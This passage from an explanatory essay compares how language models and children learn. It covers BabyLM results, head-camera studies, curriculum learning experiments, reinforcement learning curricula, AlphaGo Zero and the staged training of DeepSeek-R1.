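All the designs in the table are neural networks that learn by backpropagation, and nearly all are transformers or close relatives. Even the LSTM, the most distant of them, came from the same research tradition and learns from the same prediction errors. Because the designs share most of their assumptions, the small differences between recent ones show only that the choice matters little within this family, not that any architecture would work.

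The comparisons also hold the learning algorithm constant apart from small changes, such as a different rule for the size of each adjustment, so they can't show whether a new algorithm would do much better. They also can't test Byrnes's view that general intelligence needs a brain-like algorithm nobody has discovered yet.

The text collections are similar too. Most of the recent ones are selected from the same web archive, and people wrote nearly all of that text to communicate with each other. Nobody tested a collection of shuffled words, which would have made every design perform equally badly and made the effect of data look almost unlimited. How large each effect looks depends on how bad the tested alternatives are.

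A design can also reduce the amount of data a learner needs, not just the compute. Suppose a new design learned as much from a million words as a transformer learns from a billion, but needed twice as many operations. By the measure in the table, its gain would be one half. A developer with plenty of text would reject it, but it would be by far the best design on the list for a learner that will only ever hear as many words as a child does.

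## Can a machine learn from as little as a child does?

Children are far more sample-efficient than language models, meaning that they need much less experience to reach a given level of skill. A child can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), and a 13-year-old has heard roughly that many. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 for every word the 13-year-old has heard. For Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model, the ratio was more than 10,000 to 1, according to the website of BabyLM, a competition to train models on about as many words as a child hears.

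Chinchilla's scaling law gives a rough estimate of how well a transformer would learn from so little text. Under the corrected formula, the error from limited text is about 0.02 with 36 trillion tokens and about 2.2 with 133 million tokens, or 100 million words. The latter is more than the 1.8 of error that no model can avoid. The exact figure of 2.2 is unreliable, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to longer training runs.

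### What the ratio leaves out

A model also learns a lot that no child knows. Qwen3 covers 119 languages, as well as law, medicine and programming. Even a very efficient learner has to read a fact before knowing it. Yian Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that models learned most of the tested grammar from 10 to 100 million words, but needed billions to learn common-sense knowledge. A fair comparison between a model and a child should therefore use a skill that both have.

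Children also get a great deal of experience that isn't words. Yann LeCun compares it with a language model's training text in bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, so the child's brain has received about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes from the eyes. Qwen3's training text is about the same size, 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes at about three bytes per token. But most of what a small child sees is the same few rooms, and sight can't be the main reason children learn language from so few words, since blind children start talking at close to the usual age.

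Children can also act on what they see, other people answer them, and evolution gave them a head start. These advantages may explain why machines still need more data than children do.

### A hundred million words

In the BabyLM Challenge, held every year since 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller contest. The organisers supply a collection of text that includes conversations with children, film subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopaedia articles, though entrants can now choose their own. At first, entrants could go through the text as often as they liked. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that entries with more compute tended to do better, so the organisers set a limit of about ten passes from 2025.

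BLiMP, one of the main tests, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The cats chase Tim" and "The cats chases Tim". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports best scores of 81% for training on 10 million words and 86% for 100 million, both by GPT-BERT. One person scores a little under 90%, and the combined judgement of 20 people scores 96%. So on ordinary grammar, a model trained on as many words as a child hears gets fairly close to an adult, but only by reading them several times.

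Ideas about how to order the text were popular with entrants. The winners mostly changed something else:

| Round | New rules | Best at language tasks with 100 million words | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 10 or 100 million words | ELC-BERT | Architecture: each layer uses a mixture of all the earlier layers |
| **2024** | Official collection of pictures with text | GPT-BERT | Objective: fill in missing words as well as predict the next one |
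| **2025** | About ten passes; feedback from a teacher model | Simple Diffusion | Objective: restore text with varying amounts hidden |

In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) again found that curricula were the most common approach but that new objectives and architectures worked better. Progress had slowed, and Simple Diffusion averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while the best version of the previous year's GPT-BERT, retrained under the new limit, averaged 63.0. Curricula have had one partial success outside the main competition. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) lists among its top submissions a small model trained on short passages before longer ones.

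*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026), an entry in the 2026 round, directly compared the effects of a new architecture and a new objective. The architecture changes some of a transformer's attention so that it passes on how two words are related instead of what the other word contains. The objective makes the model predict its own next internal state. The new architecture helped more with grammar, while the new objective helped the model predict how long people take to read each word. The best model ranked sixth of 55 on the 100-million-word leaderboard when the paper was written.

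Models do much worse on the constructions that linguists find most interesting. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb "can" to the front. A learner who moved the first auxiliary verb instead would say "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama (1987) found that children between three and five don't make this mistake, although they rarely hear sentences that would rule it out. Bazin and colleagues describe models that still didn't learn the right rule after training on nearly 10 million words of conversation with children. On another set of questions, models barely beat chance even with 50 million words. Children have heard about that many by age five, when their grammar is close to an adult's.

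A more serious failing for general intelligence is that Charpentier and colleagues couldn't get models of this kind to learn new tasks reliably from examples in a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the mechanism needed for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. So a transformer trained on as many words as a child hears may learn decent grammar without becoming a flexible learner.

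### Through one child's eyes

Text alone leaves out what words refer to. For a collection called SAYCam, three families recorded about two hours of video a week with a camera on their child's head. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) reports 194 hours from one of the children, known as S, between the ages of 6 and 30 months. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of S's recordings to teach a network what words mean. The network learned to give similar internal descriptions to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different ones to frames and words that didn't belong together.

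The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures from the recordings. It chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network that learned in a similar way from 400 million captioned pictures, got about 67%. On new pictures of objects against a plain background, S's network got about 35%. It also learned mostly names for things, whereas a two-year-old uses verbs, asks for juice and says no. But the recordings covered only about 1% of S's waking hours, so the child had far more experience to learn from.

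Newer recordings cover more children. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) uses BabyView, which has more than 800 hours of sharper video from 31 children. Bria Long and colleagues (2025), who collected it, found that networks improved as they trained on more of the video but remained worse than networks trained on tidier collections, especially at vision. This is partly because adults often talk about things the child isn't looking at. Alvin Tan and colleagues (2025) found that words clearly match what is in view much less often in a baby's day than in the data that AI companies use.

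Sound may be a more promising source. In November 2026 the Russian science site N + 1 reported that a network trained on a thousand days of audio recordings of babies' surroundings expanded its vocabulary at a similar pace to children. But this doesn't show that the network knew as much about each word as children do.

A baby's view of the world may also have advantages that nobody has fully exploited yet. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) examines head-camera pictures of babies' mealtimes and suggests that seeing the same few objects again and again helps babies recognise new ones. A collection of images from the web is more like one picture each of a million different cups. If the paper is right, some of the gap between children and machines comes from how the data is selected, which would support the education claim.

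### Priors, play and parents

If inborn priors explain why children need so little data, a model that starts with the right assumptions should need much less text. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) tested this by training models first on music, artificial grammars or cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple rules. The models made smaller errors on language as a result, but adding more language produced the same improvement more efficiently. These may have been the wrong priors. In MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (2025), the computer scientist Jacob Andreas says that what evolution gave infants has very little to do with language and much more to do with general problems of reasoning and learning.

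The psychologist Alison Gopnik puts more weight on exploration. She argues that a long childhood lets children try things with no immediate use while adults feed and protect them. With Christopher Lucas and others (2014), she tested four-year-olds and adults on a machine that lit up only when two particular blocks were on it together. The children were better at working this out, because the adults tended to assume a single block was responsible.

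Young children can also design simple experiments. Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Laura Schulz (2011) showed preschoolers that some beads made a toy play music and others didn't, then gave them two beads joined together. About half the children pulled the beads apart and tried each one separately. Hardly any did so in another group, who had seen every bead work and so had nothing to find out.

On this explanation, a learner that chooses its own experience should need much less of it than one that receives the same experience passively. Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) tested this with pairs of kittens. One kitten walked around and pulled a small carousel, while the other rode in it and saw nearly the same things. The walking kittens learned to judge depth normally, but the riders did not. A network trained on S's videos is like the riding kitten, because S decided where to look.

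So far the evidence from language models is weaker. The winner of the 10-million-word contest in 2025 concentrated its training on the words it predicted least accurately, and averaged 58.3 on the language tasks against 57.3 for the best GPT-BERT. But choosing which word in a sentence to study is a very limited form of exploration. Gopnik also sees language models as a means of passing on what people have already found, like a library. The new proofs of 2026 show that they now do more than this, but the models that produced them needed enormous amounts of training, so she could still be right about why children need so little.

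Social teaching is another possible explanation. If it is right, a model that gets answers should beat one that only reads. In BabyLM's 2025 round, the best interactive entry wrote story endings, which a larger model scored for coherence, readability and creativity. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no interactive entry did better than the models that learned only from text, and that no entry trained on pictures beat the organisers' own models. However, such scores are a poor substitute for the responses of a parent who knows what the child wants. Parents may also not need to do much deliberate teaching. Bazin and colleagues cite research on the Tsimane of Bolivia, who rarely speak directly to small children, and Tsimane children still learn to talk.

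### A better way to learn

The remaining explanation is that the brain uses a better learning algorithm. If so, people should need fewer examples than machines even in subjects that evolution couldn't have prepared them for and that parents don't teach. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made this argument in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

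Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thought models were like the first student, but even more so.

Sutskever accepted that evolution might explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, since our ancestors had to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years. But our ancestors did not write programs or do algebra, so if people learn those quickly too, he said, they may just have "better machine learning, period". He suspected that this is partly because people have a robust inner sense of how well they are doing. A learner driver can tell that a turn went badly without waiting for a test result, whereas a model in reinforcement learning often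 gets no signal until it has finished the task.

Mathematics is an imperfect test because it may draw on much older abilities to deal with space and quantity. Sutskever also acknowledged that neurons might do more computing than people think, in which case the brain's advantage could be partly hardware. Some of his evidence is out of date. He described models that repeatedly fixed one bug by bringing back another, but the models of late 2026 solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. This shows that they generalise much better than he suggested, but not that they need less data to do it.

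The comparison also depends on when one starts counting a learner's data. GPT-6 Astra, when it could keep its reasoning, usually needed fewer actions than the median person to learn the games of ARC-AGI-3. So an inefficient algorithm, after trillions of words, can produce a system that learns some new tasks very efficiently, though it keeps a new skill only as long as it has its notes. Pretraining therefore does part of what evolution did for people, and comparing it only with childhood is unfair.

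Byrnes believes in an undiscovered algorithm mainly because of the cortex, which he describes as roughly 100 million repeating units that start out random and all learn in much the same way. People invented farming, science and rockets without any change in the brain's design. The instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome, so Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of each unit do, but none has led to a program that can do what the cortex does.

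Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to need a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10²¹, which a gaming chip performing 10¹⁴ operations a second could finish in about ten months. Byrnes thinks one such chip might be enough. That is hard to reconcile with Cannell's estimate that a brain-sized network needs the memory of about a thousand chips, unless most of what synapses store is unnecessary.

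One objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes replied in 2025 that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a large prize, and that a proof might still turn out to be short. Levent Alpöge has since proved it, working with Claude, as Faisal reports. The proof supports Byrnes's view that a long search can end suddenly, but Claude's role also makes it more likely that language models will find the algorithm, which Byrnes doubted.

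Transformers, Mamba and several other designs perform similarly, which other critics take as a sign of a common limit that only scale can overcome. But these designs all learn by backpropagation, so the brain may not share the limit. The cortex is still weak evidence that a better way of learning would be simple, because the brain has many other parts, including the ones that supply rewards and direct attention, and the cortex may be useless without them. The brain's sample efficiency shows that something better than current training is possible, but not that the improvement is simple or lies in one algorithm.

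### Who supplies the hard part?

BabyLM comes close to testing the claim that education is the hard part, because it holds the number of words at a child's level and lets the learner vary. If the claim were true, a reasonable learner given well-chosen text should do about as well as a child. After four rounds, no entrant has done so, and changes to the learner have helped more than changes to the teaching. Most parents succeed without knowing how language works, because they start with a baby, a learner that engineers can't yet build.

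A baby explores and gets answers, so someone who holds the education claim can fairly object that its training was never really equal to a machine's. That means the gap can't all be a failure of design. But nobody had to teach the preschoolers to pull the beads apart. To get more out of play or conversation, a learner needs curiosity and a suitable learning rule, and both are part of its design.

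Training content still limits what a given learner can do. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained models only on text that fits the American curriculum up to age 11, and compared them with otherwise identical models trained on unfiltered text. Making the models larger or giving them extra practice improved their performance on material the curriculum covered, but helped little with harder material. So what a model reads matters a great deal, as Cannell says. However, even the filtered collection had 88 billion tokens, which is about 660 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard.

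Where text is plentiful, learning inefficiently mainly costs money. Language models proved the theorems of 2026 despite it, and a company with enough chips has little reason to care. But the supply of text is finite. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, only about eight times what Qwen3 was trained on. Extra compute can replace some of the missing text. Konwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) showed that a developer could get the same result from about a fifth of the data by using stronger safeguards against memorising and combining several models. In mathematics and programming, models can also practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

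Neither remedy helps much where experience is scarce and nobody can simulate it, as with a rare disease or one company's unwritten habits. Scarcity is also a problem for most of the world's languages. BabyBabelLM, a collection of child-appropriate text for models of this size, covers 45 languages. For some of them it has only a million words, yet children who grow up with those languages learn to speak them.

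## Does the order of lessons matter?

If education is the hard part of producing general intelligence, teaching the same learner the same material in a better order should help a lot. Curriculum learning means training a machine on its material in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard. It was the most popular idea among BabyLM's entrants, though new objectives and architectures worked better there. In more than thirty years of tests, curriculum learning has usually helped a little when the learner is shown the right answers, and it can be indispensable when the learner has to find them by trial and error.

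### Sorting and pacing

Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, divide the job into two problems, which are to sort the examples by difficulty and to decide how quickly to bring in the harder ones. Suppose a network has to learn to name the objects in 10,000 photographs:

1. The experimenter gives each photograph a difficulty score. One way is to train other networks without that photograph and count how many of them get it wrong.
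2. The network starts with a pool of the 2,000 easiest photographs and picks from it at random.
3. After each pass, the experimenter adds the next 1,000, so the pool contains everything after eight additions.

The early photographs stay in the pool, so the network keeps training on them. A good experiment also trains another network on a pool that grows at the same pace but in random order. Otherwise, a benefit from starting with a small pool could be mistaken for a benefit from starting with easy photographs.

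### Starting small

The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman made the idea well known. In *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993), he made up a small language with sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls" and trained a recurrent network to predict each next word. To predict "see" after "dogs", the network has to remember that "boys" still needs a plural verb. When trained on the full language from the start, the network failed even on its training sentences.

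Elman then taught the language in five stages. The first had 10,000 simple sentences, and each later stage replaced another quarter of them with complex ones. This time the network learned the grammar and could apply it to new sentences. In a second experiment, Elman trained the network on the full language throughout, but erased its memory after every three or four words and lengthened that span in stages. The first stage took 12 passes through the sentences instead of five, but the network ended up performing just as well. With a short memory, the network can't take in long sentences as a whole, so it learns about nouns, verbs and plurals first. Elman suggested that a child's limited memory might help with language in the same way. He thought limited memory was more realistic than staged sentences, because children hear complex grammar from the beginning.

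Elman also knew of a case where starting small does harm. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up. The network has four cases to learn. If the teacher holds back the one with both switches up, the network learns that the lamp is on when at least one switch is up. That rule fits the other three cases, and the network typically can't unlearn it when the teacher adds the fourth.

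Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to repeat Elman's result with six versions of a similar language and 240 training runs. Starting with simple sentences was not better than starting with the full language in any of the six versions, and it was worse overall. It helped only when they made the language very unnatural, so that every sentence was complex and the inner clauses gave no information about the rest of the sentence. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, reported that limited memory was also unnecessary.

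Rohde and Plaut argued that such networks pick up short-range patterns first without anyone arranging it. They also tried settings close to Elman's, and training on the full language still gave a lower error, 0.088 against 0.107. But with their own settings, which included larger starting weights and smaller adjustments, the error was 0.0042, about a twentieth as much. So changing how the network learned affected the error far more than changing the order of its lessons.

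### Easy first, hard first or random

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave the method its usual name in machine learning and reported some better results. They trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It did best when it spent the first half of its training time on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. A network trained on these simpler shapes mixed with the full range did worse, so the benefit didn't come just from seeing more examples. In a language experiment, the network started with passages that used only the 5,000 most common words, and the vocabulary grew to 20,000. The curriculum improved the results slightly. The average logarithm of the right word's rank among the network's guesses was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it (lower is better).

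Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, ran a much larger test, with more than 25,000 image-recognition networks. The main experiments combined 180 ways of pacing the lessons with three orders: easy first, hard first and random. Many combinations beat the average result of ordinary training. With so many attempts, some would do so by luck, so Wu and colleagues also ran ordinary training hundreds of times and picked out the best results. No curriculum did significantly better than those, and the three orders did about equally well.

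Part of the reason may be that networks already tend to learn examples in a particular order without being given one. Wu and colleagues found that networks of similar design, trained in the ordinary way, learned the images in much the same order. This fits Rohde and Plaut's explanation of why starting with simple sentences didn't help.

Easy-first order did help when training was very short, with a tenth or a fiftieth of the usual number of steps. It also helped when the researchers scrambled between 20% and 80% of the labels. With 20% or 60% scrambled, however, the best curricula never reached the mislabelled pictures, so their advantage came from leaving out bad material rather than from the order of the lessons.

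### Saving the best text for last

Pretraining a language model resembles both situations, because web text is messy and the model usually reads most of it only once. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models, sorting the text by measures such as readability and variety of vocabulary. With the better measures, models that read easy text first needed 18% to 45% fewer steps to match the score of a model trained in random order. Under a strict easy-to-hard order, most of this lead disappeared by the end of training. Using the curriculum only as a warm-up before random order gave lasting gains of up to 3.5%. However, the main comparisons used only one model for each combination of measure and pace, so some of the best results may be due to chance.

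Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained for longer, on 300 billion tokens. One of their curricula sorted the text by the age at which people learn the words in it. Oddly, the passages it ranked as easiest tended to include computer code and tables of data. Whatever the order, the models went through the same phases of learning in the same sequence. The curricula made training steadier in small models, but the difference was smaller in a model with 410 million parameters, which is still tiny by current standards. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) describes a small test at a later stage of training, in which a random order mostly reached the same best score as the curriculum but was less stable.

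Developers of language models now often order text by quality instead of difficulty. They train first on ordinary web pages and save their best material, such as clean mathematics and code, for the end. They usually argue that the last text a network is trained on influences it most.

However, the network learns least from each example at the end of training. The learning rate sets how far each example moves the weights, and developers normally lower it during training so that the weights settle. If it falls to a tenth of its peak, the best text, if saved for last, moves the weights about a tenth as far as it would have at the peak. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that sorting text from worst to best clearly beat random order when the learning rate stayed constant, but that the advantage shrank when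 the rate fell as usual. By lowering the rate less and averaging the last few saved versions of the model, they got scores 1.64% better than with random order.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports that the best order of lessons can reverse when the learning rate schedule changes. The researchers took a model that had read 200 billion tokens of web text and continued its training with a fixed amount of mathematical text mixed in. The model learned the mathematics better when it was introduced early and diluted with web text if the learning rate fell throughout this stage, but better when it was all saved for the end if the rate stayed constant. In all 19 sets of comparisons, the best plan was to keep the rate high after the mathematics began and lower it only near the end.

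Two other reports support the same conclusion. In four runs described in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), raising the share of curated text over the last tenth of training gave the best score when the learning rate also started to fall only then. When the rate had been falling throughout training, the extra curated text slightly lowered the score. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) finds that the best place for good text can be well before the end. The best order therefore depends on how the learner updates itself, so a developer has to choose the syllabus and the learning algorithm together.

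These gains are useful but modest. Even a 45% saving in training steps is equivalent to only about 1.8 times as much compute, whereas Patel and Han found that moving from 2019's text to 2025's was equivalent to about 12 times as much. The choice of training text seems to matter much more than its order for language models.

### Learning by trial

In all these experiments the learner gets the right answer with every example, which is called supervised learning. In pretraining, the next word of the text serves as the answer. Even if a network gives the right word a chance of one in a million, backpropagation still computes how to change each weight to make that word more likely. In reinforcement learning, the learner may get a reward only when it succeeds. If it never succeeds, every attempt gets zero reward, and the learner has no information about what to change.

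Suppose a maze has ten junctions, each with one right turning and one wrong turning that ends the attempt. An agent that chooses at random gets out about once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. If a teacher starts the agent at the last junction, the agent succeeds half the time, so it needs about two attempts to find the right turning. The teacher then moves the start back one junction at a time, so the agent has only one new turning to learn at each stage. It learns the whole maze in about 20 attempts. With twenty junctions, it would need about 40 attempts with the teacher and over a million without. Real agents need many successes to learn a turning, but that makes random search slower too.

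Tim Salimans and Richard Chen (2018) at OpenAI trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which random play almost never scores. They started the agent near the end of a single recorded human game and moved the start earlier whenever the agent could match the human's score. It eventually reached 74,500 points, higher than any previously published score for a machine.

Tasks can also be too easy. An agent learns by comparing attempts that went well with attempts that went badly, so it needs some of each. If it succeeds with probability *p*, two attempts will end differently with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*):

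| Success rate | Chance that two attempts end differently |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 2% |

As the agent improves, it succeeds more often at any given task, and it learns little from a task it completes 99% of the time, even if that task was ideal when it succeeded 50% of the time. The teacher therefore has to keep checking what the agent can do, rather than just listing tasks from easy to hard in advance. Developers choose problems this way when they train language models to reason.

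*Theory of Curriculum Learning* makes a related distinction in supervised learning between how difficult an example is in general and how difficult the current learner finds it. In the simple models it analyses, a learner given examples of the same general difficulty improves fastest by training on those it currently gets most wrong. Both easy-first and hard-first methods have had successes, perhaps because researchers measured difficulty in different ways.

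### AlphaGo Zero and automatic teachers

An opponent of equal strength keeps the success rate near 50% without any teacher. AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go from the rules alone, had such an opponent because it played against itself. Its network estimated how good each move in a position was and who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations, which usually led to a better choice than the network's initial estimate. It then adjusted the network to match those choices and to predict who actually won. The improved network made later searches better, and both sides improved together.

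David Silver and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind report that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Human beginners learn early about ladders, long chases that can run across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

Even with this nearly ideal education, the design mattered a great deal. Silver and colleagues trained four architectures on the same set of games. A newer kind of layer added over 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, and using one network instead of two to predict moves and winners added about another 600. A player rated 1,200 points lower than an opponent should win about one game in a thousand.

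Self-play also leaves gaps, because the program practises only against the kinds of play it comes up with. Tony Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an attacking program to find weaknesses in KataGo, another superhuman program that learned by self-play. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo with an unusual encircling strategy, although it lost to human amateurs.

Most tasks have no opponent, so researchers write programs that act as the teacher. The one in *CLUTR* (2022) sets tasks such as mazes for two learners and is rewarded when one does much better than the other. It gets no reward for a maze that both can solve or for an impossible one, which encourages it to look for mazes that the learners can only just solve.

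*A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) directly measures how much such a syllabus can matter. Agents that trained on a generated sequence of six environments always succeeded in the end, whether they had 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 steps in each. Agents that trained on six random environments succeeded 10% of the time with the shortest training and at most 63% with longer training. Sorting the random environments by complexity raised the 10% only to 13%, so the lessons apparently have to build on one another as well as get harder. This is one fairly small experiment, but the gap is far larger than any that order has produced in pretraining.

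### How children's lessons are ordered

A child's own growth sets part of the order. Newborns have blurry sight, which sharpens over the following months. Lukas Vogelsang, Pawan Sinha and colleagues (2018) suggested that the early blur may help, because it forces the brain to take in whole faces before it can rely on fine detail. Children who have cataracts removed late start with sharper sight than a newborn's, and many have lasting trouble telling faces apart. But these children also missed years of sight, so the lack of early blur may not be the cause. The researchers also trained networks on faces, and those that started with blurred pictures coped better with a range of blur than those that saw only sharp ones.

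Saber Sheybani and colleagues (2023) tested the order of a baby's experience more directly, using video from cameras on infants' heads. Networks learned best when they trained on the youngest infants' video first. Very young babies can't move around much, so their view is simple and changes slowly. Elman's idea about memory is less certain. Children end up better than adults at some parts of a language, but this could have many other causes.

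Babies also choose what to look at. Celeste Kidd and colleagues (2012) showed seven- and eight-month-olds sequences of events, some more predictable than others. The babies were most likely to look away when the next event was either very predictable or very surprising. They were following, without a teacher, much the same rule that Bengio and colleagues had recommended for machines in 2009, which was to use examples "neither too easy nor too hard".

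Adults adjust their lessons as well, often without noticing. Brandon Roy and colleagues (2009) analysed recordings of nearly everything one boy heard at home between the ages of nine months and two years. His carers used a given word in shorter and shorter sentences until about the time he first said it, then in longer ones again.

In school, mixing different kinds of problems can work better than teaching one kind at a time. Doug Rohrer and colleagues (2020) ran a trial in 54 mathematics classes of twelve- and thirteen-year-olds. Half the classes practised one kind of problem at a time, and the other half got the same problems mixed up. On a surprise test a month later, the mixed group averaged 61% and the others 38%. When all the problems on a page are of the same kind, pupils don't have to work out which method to use. Machine learning researchers also normally shuffle their training examples,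 and have found it hard to get better results with other orders.

Matching lessons to ability can also make a large difference. In many Indian schools the official syllabus is far ahead of what most pupils can do. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2016) evaluated a programme in Uttar Pradesh that grouped children by reading level rather than age. After about 50 days of teaching, the children's language scores rose by 0.7 standard deviations relative to other schools, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about three-quarters of the class. Staff of the charity Pratham led the teaching with help from village volunteers, so the extra teachers may explain some of the gain. The method is simple, but government teachers in two other states didn't adopt it after being trained.

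## What does teaching add in the training of current models?

Training a language model can look a lot like teaching a child. Developers train the model on text, then on worked examples, then on problems for which its answers are marked. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published unusually full details of these stages, including a case in which training transformed a model without any change to its architecture.

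### Reading, instruction and practice

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training that began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a transformer with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek had pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's vocabulary, grammar and facts, but the resulting model is a poor assistant because it continues whatever text it gets. It may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Pretraining is also only loosely comparable to reading, because a person who opens a book already has a working mind, while the network starts with random weights.

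In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model questions with good answers, and it learns to imitate those answers by predicting them token by token, until it can produce similar ones. This is instruction only in a loose sense, because the learning rule is the same as in pretraining and nobody explains anything to the model.

Reinforcement learning is closer to practice. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Unlike a pupil, who can ask where a mistake was, the model usually gets one score for the whole answer. If an answer reaches the right result despite a wrong step, the update makes that step more likely too.

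DeepSeek alternated between demonstrations and practice to produce its R1 model, and tested it after each stage. The first row of the table is a separate model, R1-Zero, which had practice and no demonstrations:

| Latest stage | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Following exact instructions | Answers a judge preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Zero: practice only** | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| **R1: a few thousand worked solutions** | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
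| **R1: practice on reasoning problems** | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| **R1: 800,000 more examples** | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| **R1: practice that included general requests** | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The first demonstrations made R1 much better than R1-Zero at doing what users ask, but worse at mathematics, which DeepSeek blames on the small number of examples. Practice then recovered most of the loss. The demonstrations also gave R1 a conversational style. Annotators had rewritten some of R1-Zero's reasoning that way because users like reasoning in the first person. DeepSeek warns that the style mostly reflects the company's engineering and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

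About 600,000 of the 800,000 later examples were reasoning problems, mostly with solutions the model had written. DeepSeek sampled several attempts at each problem and kept the correct ones. Instruction and practice are hard to separate here, because the model learns from its own correct solutions.

### R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the cleaner experiment. DeepSeek skipped the demonstrations and trained the base model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It instructed the model only to reason first and then answer. The model got one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. For programming problems, the grader ran the model's code on a set of tests.

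The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the learning algorithm, called GRPO, compared them with each other. An answer with reward *r* gets the score

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Suppose four answers are right and all 16 have the right format. Counting only correctness, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one answer is right, it scores +3.9, so a rare success gets a bigger push. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

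AIME is an American competition for strong secondary-school students. After 10,400 updates, the model's average score on the 2024 exams had risen from 15.6% to 77.9% (71% in the first version of the paper). When the model answered each question 16 times and only its most common answer counted, it scored 86.7%, well above the average human competitor.

The architecture had not changed, but the model had learned to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work, tried other approaches and used the word "wait" more often. Some of the improvement depended on how long the answers were allowed to be. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to about 65,000 tokens after 8,200 updates, both the score and the typical length jumped. So training taught the model to use more computation on a hard problem, which its architecture had always allowed.

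R1-Zero seems to have learned to reason partly from its pretraining text, not entirely on its own. DeepSeek acknowledges that this text contained a lot of reasoning about mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones.

### New abilities or old ones?

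Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If practice creates new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model can't solve however often it tries.

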